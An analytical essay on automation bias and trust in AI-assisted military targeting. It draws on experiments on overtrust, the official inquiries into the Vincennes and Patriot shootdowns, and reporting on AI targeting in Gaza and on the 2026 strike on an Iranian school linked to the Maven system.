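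According to a reader's summary below Schneier's post, both experiments compared recommendations from AI with those from human analysts. In the second, participants also saw three items of source data, and their preference for the human analysts shrank. If this is accurate, soldiers were less willing to accept a strike recommendation from AI than from a human analyst. The comparison does not show whether they accepted too many recommendations from either.

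The explanations reduced aversion, but this is not necessarily an improvement, since an explanation that made every strike look better founded would do the same. Another reader wondered whether the participants were more careful because they knew that researchers were observing them. This is a fair concern about any such experiment, especially one with soldiers whose army had already been widely criticized for its use of AI.

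### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

The strongest evidence of excessive trust comes from civilians. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which a robot advised participants on drone strikes. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight greyscale images in succession, for 650 milliseconds each, with a symbol showing whether the place contained enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. The robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could change their answer and then decided whether to fire a missile.

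The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot introduced itself as fallible. In the first experiment, 135 people nevertheless reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent after a disagreement. In the second experiment, 423 people took part online and reversed 67.3 per cent of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Participants changed their decisions to fire or hold back about as often as their identifications.

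In the first experiment, the robot disagreed with participants in half of the trials, and they almost always kept their answers when it agreed. Their overall accuracy must therefore have been about 63 per cent, lower than it would have been without the robot.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized machine in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the online experiment, participants changed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed with them, and 65.1 per cent when the disagreement came from a plain machine using a text box. Most military software looks more like the text box, so its lack of a face does little to stop it from swaying users.

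Participants' initial confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, it averaged 49 per cent among those who reversed their answers and 66 per cent among those who held firm. Participants were also less willing to change an identification from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally, which suggests that they took the decision to kill seriously.

Holbrook and colleagues did not design the task to imitate real targeting. Participants had nothing left to check once the symbols had disappeared, whereas a drone operator can often replay the video or ask for another camera. The experiment therefore shows how people decide when their own memory is the only alternative to the machine, which may be the situation of an operator whose video link has just failed. The results are a much weaker guide to how operators decide when they still have evidence to examine.

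### What officers say about trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College studied the attitudes of more senior people in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), which reports a conjoint experiment on AI for strategic decisions. Respondents in this type of experiment judge invented options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their judgement. For example, an officer might rate a system that recommends military options under close human oversight, and then one with less oversight. According to the conference abstract, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), the experiment took place in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

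In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) examines service members' trust in AI on the battlefield. He writes on the Modern War Institute site that he varied nine attributes of the technology and asked service members how willing they would be to work with it. Here too, their trust in AI partners depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Overall, they questioned the merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-equal adversary.

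A conjoint experiment can establish what causes an officer to report more trust, but not what that officer would do on duty when a system recommends the wrong building. Lushenko points to a related gap in the title of an earlier article, where he writes that officers can approve the use of military AI they do not trust and calls this a serious problem (Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*). An officer might do so because, for example, the enemy has similar weapons or there is no time to do the work by hand.

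Cadets show a similar mixture of interest and caution. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of US military cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and say such work shows trust in AI in theory alongside a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". In Kahn and colleagues' own sample, cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, whereas more of the public agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

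These answers match the cadets' greater resistance to wrong advice as a group. But a combined measure of trust in AI did not predict which individuals followed wrong advice, and its averages were nearly equal, at 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public. In the nine-country survey, trust had some effect on switching. Whether the algorithm had been tested mattered more to respondents with above-average trust in AI than to more distrustful ones.

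People may also sincerely describe themselves as more independent than they are. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, compared advice from a robot with advice from a human. Participants advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly. When they followed its advice, they gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives.

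Those reasons may well have been the real ones, but people who have read a recommendation cannot easily tell how they would have reasoned without it. Skitka's students also relied on their aid more than their stated trust suggested, so an armed force whose operators report healthy scepticism in a survey still knows little about how many wrong recommendations they approve.

### Too much trust or too little

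The behavioural results conflict less than they seem to, because the right amount of reliance depends on how good the person is at the task. Suppose a question has two possible answers. A person is right with probability *p*, an aid is right with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the aid is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

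This exceeds one half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. If both kinds of error are equally serious, a person should follow the aid only when it is more accurate than they are. The table uses the practice scores of the public and the cadets, and the accuracy of first answers in Holbrook's first experiment.

| Accuracy of the aid | Aid is right in a disagreement with the public (52%) | With Holbrook's participants (72%) | With the cadets (77%) |
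|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 28% | 23% |
| 70% | 68% | 48% | 41% |
| 90% | 89% | 78% | 73% |

When an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with them, an average member of the public should change their answer and an average cadet should keep theirs. Judged only by whether they switched, the member of the public might seem gullible and the cadet stubborn, although both would be making the best use of the advice.

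The calculation also shows where participants in Holbrook's experiments went wrong. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Following the robot would have been reasonable if it had been better than they were, but they believed this without evidence. They received no feedback on any trial, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Horowitz argues in the podcast that people would soon notice an algorithm that was no better than a coin toss and would rely on it very little. This is plausible when people learn the results quickly, but for many strikes they do not.

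The seriousness of each error also changes the answer. If wrongly striking civilians is nine times as bad as wrongly letting an enemy go, a soldier should fire only when the target is more than 90 per cent likely to be an enemy. It is then good judgement to reject a strike recommendation that is 85 per cent likely to be right, even though most such rejections will be wrong. This may explain some of the reluctance that the Israeli experiments found in cases of high collateral damage. But it would not explain a preference for human analysts unless the soldiers also thought the analysts were more accurate.

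The experiments also use different standards of comparison. *Black Box Warfare* appears to test whether soldiers trust a machine less than a human analyst, while Holbrook and colleagues test whether people trust a machine more than they should. The same person can do both. A soldier who accepts 80 per cent of an analyst's wrong recommendations and 60 per cent of a machine's is averse to the machine by the first standard but relies on it far too much by the second.

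The timing of advice may also matter. In both the aircraft task and the drone simulation, people answered before they saw any advice, which reduced over-reliance in the laboratory. Operators of software such as Maven often see the machine's label first, so they would probably accept more wrong advice than the cadets did, unless they have learned from experience where the system fails.

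## Official inquiries into the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

No lives were at stake in the experiments, whereas official inquiries into shootdowns cover trained crews in combat. Investigators can sometimes compare a crew's account with the data its computers stored. Two cases come up often in writing on military AI. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft. The Vincennes crew came to believe things that its own system's data contradicted, while the Patriot crew that fired on the British aircraft believed its system, which was wrong.

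### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Iranian military aircraft also used the airport, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the American holiday weekend.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and the comments of his superiors. Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis system. In the table, times are GMT and distances are in nautical miles.

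| Time | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 47 miles, sending identification code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | An operator designates it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only code 6760 | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship reports an F-14 to its commander; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
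| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | One operator recalls that it began to descend between 25 and 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet | An air controller recalls 7,700 feet |
| 06:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, 380 knots | The operator who had reported the F-14 recalls 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |

The Vincennes fired its first missile when the aircraft was 10 miles away. It struck at 13,500 feet, while the airliner was still climbing inside its assigned air corridor, and all 290 people on board died.

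Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the aircraft. In that time one of his guns jammed, and the ship turned so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles. His air-warfare officer wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm a fighter. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings. Some addressed an "Iranian F-14" and others an unidentified aircraft on a given course, so an airline pilot who heard them might not have known they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

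### How the airliner became an F-14

The military code probably came from another aircraft. To read a code, the operator had to set his equipment to a particular distance, and this setting did not follow the aircraft he had selected on his screen. He left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. In that case, the operator mistook its reply for the airliner's when he announced an F-14.

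The altitude error is harder to explain. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer who reported the descent had misread his display, or had called out distances that others took for altitudes. Two Navy medical specialists proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts new information to fit that belief. Three other crew members supported the petty officer's account, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have reached it independently. Memory errors may have added to the confusion. An air-control supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. Fogarty matched that figure to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling.

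The air-warfare officer passed the reports of a descent to Captain Rogers as fact. The correct altitude was available on the officer's own console, but he later testified that he "had no reason to doubt" his operators. The ship's large screens, which Rogers relied on, could not show altitude as it changed.

Rogers had also weakened an earlier check by moving his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him for operations in the Gulf. There the officer handled radio reports as well as air defence. His inexperienced replacement acted mostly as another console operator. Many people on the ship were watching the aircraft, but they were passing on one another's conclusions, so their agreement added little evidence.

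### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

*What is Human in Judgment?*, by Kahn and colleagues, says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its identification. It presents the case as a warning about algorithm aversion. It cites *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also by Kahn and colleagues, which makes a similar claim based on a 2018 magazine article.

The Navy's report does not support the claim that Aegis identified the airliner as an F-14. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this was still a matter for human judgement. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a Mode III code. Both facts were consistent with an airliner but did not prove it was one, because military aircraft can also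 send Mode III codes and Iranian ones sometimes followed civilian routes. Crew members designated the aircraft as assumed hostile and then as an F-14.

The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim, that the crew had better information than it used. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his system. But there was no machine verdict for the crew to overrule, and the false F-14 report began when an operator trusted a reading from his equipment without checking which aircraft it came from. Misleading displays and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, explain the case better than distrust of algorithms does.

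A correct altitude report might not have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had very little time left. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display would have removed one error but might not have changed the decision to fire.

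### An error without a culprit

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no disciplinary action. Crist nevertheless gave the air-warfare officer a non-punitive letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names the officer as Commander Lustig. Crowe objected that nobody can double-check every report in battle, and that a non-punitive letter should be private, which the publicity had made impossible. Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered Crist to withdraw the letter on 19 August 1988.

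While the findings were still leaking out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators had been blamed and Aegis had not. This resembles the wider complaint that operators are blamed for a system's faults, but the Pentagon ultimately held none of the operators culpable. Crowe held Iran principally responsible, for starting the gunboat battle and letting an airliner fly into it. Fogarty had said only that Iran must share the responsibility.

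The inquiry gave the public a more accurate account than the Pentagon's first statements. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty's report corrected all three points within seven weeks. President Reagan sent Iran a note of deep regret but did not formally apologize, and the two governments reached an agreement in 1996, according to the encyclopedia article *Iran Air Flight 655*.

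Although Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, he recommended changing the design. He wanted the large screens to be able to show altitude, and the code reader to follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. Crowe added that the display should show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that commanders needed a way to separate crucial data from the rest. Fogarty also proposed that some target drones in missile exercises fly like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire. He drafted a clearer radio warning that would state the aircraft's own code and position, and asked for research on stress in modern warships. The Navy later ran its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress research programme, whose studies of the Vincennes pointed to the design of the Aegis displays, among other causes.

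### A Tornado that looked like a missile

The Patriot shootdowns happened during the invasion of Iraq. On 22 March 2003, the second of a pair of Royal Air Force Tornados was shot down while returning to its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. It gives a sequence of events but does not time them to the second, as the record from the Vincennes does.

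The Tornado had just begun its descent when a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on its radar screen. It indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification query, received no reply, and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence, and it did. The Patriot missile hit the Tornado at nearly 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and the navigator, whom the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* (2003) names as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

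Here the machine did make the classification, and the crew acted on it, which is a commission error in the plain sense. The British board identified eight contributory factors, and several of them had arisen long before the crew's last minute:

- Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
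- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the classification.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
- The aircraft followed the published return procedure, whose authors had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

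The missing codes may have mattered less than this list suggests. If the power failure completely disabled the Tornado's equipment, the aircraft would not have answered a query in the second mode either.

The board also found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Had the crew waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. But a crew can weigh that risk only if it knows that the displayed symbol is sometimes wrong, and this crew had little reason to think so. Laboratory participants who had seen an aid fail in training checked it more often, which suggests that practice with false alarms might have helped.

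### A battery on its own

FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the Patriot was "operating in autonomous mode". In the British inquiry, "autonomous" means that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, and people still made the decision to launch. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

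This makes the Tornado case unusually relevant to the idea that AI will let isolated units fight on. The battery had a powerful sensor, software that interpreted its data and authority to defend itself, but it lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose identification equipment had failed. The software let the cut-off unit keep fighting but did not replace the information it had lost. Better software might have classified the Tornado correctly, but the crew could not have learned from it that a returning British aircraft was due unless someone had entered the flight schedule while the links still worked.

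### The American fighter and the Defense Science Board

In the same campaign, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Kahn and colleagues list both this and the Tornado shootdown as cases in which Patriot misclassified a coalition aircraft. The British board did not investigate the F/A-18 shootdown, so its findings about the one-minute decision, the missing codes and the radio link apply only to the Tornado. In a third incident, Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar.

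The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. Its full report is classified, but a summary is public. SpaceNews reports that the board concluded Patriot had too much autonomy and operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor identification of friendly aircraft and the failure to combine Patriot's data with that from other sensors. According to Kahn and colleagues, it described a series of human and mechanical failures and found the displays, software and operating philosophy unsuited to the mission.

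The finding about autonomy needs care because, in at least some of these incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Adding a second approval step would have achieved little if the second person had looked at the same symbol with the same training. The board's complaint about sensors points to a more useful remedy, because a second radar that had followed the aircraft out of Iraq could have given the operator a reason to disagree with the system.

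The board harshly criticized the institutions behind the system. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, it called the problem that led to the shootdowns "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that the problem had never led to a robust fix. If the Pentagon knew of the weakness before the war, the people who left it in place bear more of the responsibility than they otherwise would, and a crew that had a minute to discover it bears less.

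### Two allies and one inquiry

The Patriot battery that killed the Tornado's two British crew members was American, so Britain had no command over the soldiers who operated it. The two countries investigated in parallel and shared evidence. The British board had the Tornado's wreckage and data recorder, as well as witness statements from both sides, and it praised the US Army's cooperation.

Its influence over American practice was nevertheless indirect. It could recommend that American investigators receive its full report, and that British liaison officers at Central Command ask what the Americans had done about their own findings. The government had more control over its own equipment. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command also recommended that every aircraft have its identification equipment checked by radio after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every type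 of failure. By May 2004 the ministry was implementing the recommendations.

The British summary describes the Patriot crew's actions without blaming the crew, because it had followed its rules of engagement. None of the recommendations the summary lists concerns discipline. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister, told Parliament that the misidentification was the immediate cause but that "no single cause was to blame". Parliament received a fairly full explanation about 14 months after the deaths, although it had no authority over the army that had fired. The Arms Control Association reported that the US Army's Inspector General was also studying Patriot's performance.

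### Two services with similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offer comparable modes, from manual identification to firing without a human command. Kahn and colleagues therefore attribute much of the difference in how crews rely on them to differences between the Army and the Navy. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a crew has very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics within the Army's research laboratory found that training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in using judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it.

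The Navy had several qualified sailors share the job of identifying an aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically. According to a training manual, the identification equipment might be faulty, and sailors should send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact.

Such habits plausibly affect how much people rely on a machine, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so its warnings may partly reflect lessons from that case. The services also had different tasks. A ballistic missile leaves less time for discussion than most aircraft do, and people under the army's protection could be killed if its crews had to deliberate over every track.

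The Navy's scepticism might not have saved the Tornado either. Under the same manual, a crew that is short of time and does not receive the correct reply must assume that the contact is an enemy. A sailor following this rule would have had one minute and no reply, as the Patriot crew did. Distrusting the equipment protects a friendly aircraft only when the crew has another way to identify it and enough time to use it.

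The two cases call for different remedies. The Vincennes's consoles already showed the correct altitude, but the crew needed it displayed where the decision-makers would see it, and they needed someone assigned to challenge the spoken reports. The Patriot battery needed narrower criteria and a second source of information, which would have helped more than putting a more sceptical operator at the same screen.

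### The limits of hindsight

Inquiries are good at reconstructing a sequence of events, and they can expose practices that no experiment would reveal, such as leaving a code reader pointed at an airfield after the aircraft had flown on. But the Vincennes record has an important gap, because the tapes did not preserve what Rogers, his air-warfare officer or his tactical officer did at their own consoles. The finding that the air-warfare officer never checked the altitude therefore rests on testimony. The investigators also lacked the airliner's flight recorders and wreckage. Fogarty belonged to the staff of Central Command, which was in charge of the Gulf operation, and an outsider might have judged the command's own arrangements more severely. This does not make his findings wrong, and the tapes strongly support the most embarrassing of them.

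The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft. Her captain judged it no threat because its course would not bring it close to his ship, it emitted no fighter radar, and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as an airliner. The available information therefore allowed a better judgement than the one made on the Vincennes. But the aircraft was not flying towards the Sides, and the Sides was not fighting gunboats, so it is unclear how her crew would have acted in Rogers's place.

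Inquiries reveal even less about how often such errors occur. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot appears to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles as well as the two friendly aircraft. Friendly aircraft were therefore 18 per cent of the 11 targets, an alarming share for anyone deciding whether to trust a Patriot crew's next launch. A pilot would want to know the risk of flying past a battery, which depends on how many friendly flights Patriot radars tracked. If they had tracked 10,000, to use an invented number, that risk would have been one in 5,000.

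In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. A sailor could reasonably have learned from this that an aircraft worth challenging was almost always military. But one control centre in the region handled more than 1,700 commercial flights in a single week that July, and the ships had no reason to challenge most of them.

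To estimate an error rate, an armed force would have to record the occasions when a crew nearly fired and why it stopped. Neither inquiry had such records. If the Patriot crew had waited 20 seconds longer and seen the symbol change, it would not have fired, and the Army might never have learned that a Tornado could meet its criteria for a missile.

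## AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

Investigators of the Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns could examine recorded data and, in the Tornado case, wreckage. For the wars in Gaza and Iran, most of what the public knows about AI's part in particular strikes comes from journalists quoting unnamed soldiers and officials. These sources may know facts that their governments have not admitted. They may also have reasons to blame someone else, or a machine, and outsiders cannot check their accounts against the records.

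### Lavender, the Gospel and the limits commanders set

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described Israeli targeting software in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Another, Lavender, rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

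The officers told Abraham that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Before the army allowed this, its staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correct. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had marked about 3,700 people wrongly. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Confirming the target's sex would not have caught any case in which the software had mistaken a man for a militant.

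By their own account, these officers were following a policy. Their superiors knew the error rate, accepted it and did not require anyone to examine the underlying intelligence. Given the error rate and the stakes, the team as a whole was complacent, but a more attentive individual officer could have changed little without breaking with the routine.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about terminology, since software that combines sources and produces a rating could be called either a database or AI. The disagreement about checking is more substantial, because a 20-second approval is not an independent examination. Officers may have skipped an examination that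 the directives required. Records of how long they spent on each target could settle the matter, but the army has not published any.

Later reporting focused more on the limits commanders had set for civilian deaths. Abraham's sources had already said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. In December 2024 The New York Times, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier conflicts, the limit had rarely reached 10. The military acknowledged its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

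A limit on bystander deaths per strike can affect the death toll more than an operator's haste. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 people whom software has marked as militants, 100 of them wrongly, and each strike also kills the 20 bystanders that the limit allows. The strikes then kill 20,100 people who are not militants. Perfect checking would prevent the 100 mistaken strikes and save 2,100 of these people. Lowering the limit to five bystanders, with no checking, would save 15,000. Many real strikes killed fewer people than the limit allowed, so these totals are not an estimate for Gaza.

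Haste and permissive limits also both stemmed from the demand for new targets. According to The New York Times, Israel used up much of its list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find new ones on a vast scale. Commanders who want many targets quickly have reason to relax the limits and shorten the reviews.

### Maven in the opening attack on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By 11 March, the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel had hit 3,400 in more than 6,000 strikes, according to an article published that day in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and based on Washington Post reporting.

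The Maven Smart System, which had sped up targeting in American exercises, was central to this campaign. It combines more than 150 data inputs. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. Commanders could ask the system to list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it could read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

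Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports this comparison and gives the fullest account of the worst known error of the war. Its main sources are unnamed officials who took part in the review and said they could not share everything they knew.

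### A school recorded as a naval base

The error concerned the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite force separate from Iran's regular army. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that by 2016 the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base. Commercial images from 2018 show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

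The American target record still listed the building as part of a naval facility. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets. Each entry has a number, and according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, particular agencies and commands are responsible for keeping its intelligence up to date.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that an intelligence analyst noted the change in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database entry.

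The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the painted walls and play markings were already there. A sharp enough picture would have shown that the building was no longer part of a base, so the age of the image cannot be the whole explanation. Someone also had to compare the image with the database label or look for other evidence, such as the Iranian business listings where Reuters found the school after the strike.

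The entry went into Maven with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. It then went through the remaining stages of review, which have traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. But several reviewers add little protection if they all start from the same record. For example, a lawyer deciding whether a Revolutionary Guards naval facility is a lawful target will normally conclude that it is.

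### Deaths and missiles

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian working week. Accounts differ on how many people died.

| Source of the figure | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | At least 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times, June 2026 | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
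| Los Angeles Times, September 2026 | More than 150 | At least 123 |

Newswav gives a total of 175. Amnesty and the Los Angeles Times report fairly similar numbers of children, while state media's figure is about 45 higher.

The number of missiles is also uncertain. Newswav, citing satellite images, describes at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that one missile hit the school, and later that two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds. The Iranian Red Crescent says that the school was bombed twice, 40 minutes apart, according to Anadolu's *ABD, İran'daki okul saldırısında istihbaratın uyarılarını dikkate almadı*. Forty minutes might have been long enough for someone watching the first impact to stop a second strike. No published account from American officials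 explains the timing.

### From human error to reliance on AI

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated DIA data. By then many people suspected that AI had chosen the school, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask about the use of AI.

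A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, rejected that suspicion. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who had compiled the target lists. The compound was a fixed target that the military would have selected long in advance, and the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thought AI was unlikely to have made this mistake, because it could have compared far more images or found the school by searching the internet.

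This explanation partly described normal practice. Albergotti wrote that the site "would have been" on such a list and that people would have reviewed it in the last 24 to 48 hours. If the reviewers had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for software to compare old and new satellite images. It was unclear whether anyone had asked for this comparison.

The officials who described the inquiry in September also said that some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. They listed this alongside outdated intelligence, cuts in the staff who protect civilians and too little time to finalise targets.

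The two explanations are compatible. People created the wrong entry years before Maven became central to targeting, and reliance on Maven may have kept others from finding it. Together they also suggest how a team can lose a check without anyone deciding to remove it. Some of the people expected the software to detect anything odd first, but if Albergotti's description of common practice applies, the software would compare the images only after a person had noticed a problem.

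Albergotti claims that AI would have avoided the mistake. Image-comparison software might well have found the new walls, but it would have prevented the mistake only if somebody had run it on this building and acted on the result.

### What Palantir says about Maven

A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in the system or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often work from assumptions that differ from the contract.

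Even if the company's denial is correct, it leaves open what users had been told. Palantir now employs former senior military officials, some of whom keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. They were close enough to users that they could have heard what people expected of Maven, but there is no public evidence that any of them encouraged the mistaken belief or knew about it. The officials who described the inquiry could not say why staff held that belief.

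After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The functions have reportedly caught some anomalies. Their addition suggests that Maven previously lacked such checks or had weaker ones, which supports the view that users had overestimated it. Users can now more reasonably expect Maven to catch these errors, but staff will need to know what share of stale records the new functions miss. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published that figure.

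### The warnings that commanders reportedly set aside

In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had approved strikes despite warnings about old data. Alerts in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had shown that some records needed checking again. The report, summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), relied on three people familiar with the decisions. Two of them said that the commanders acted for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

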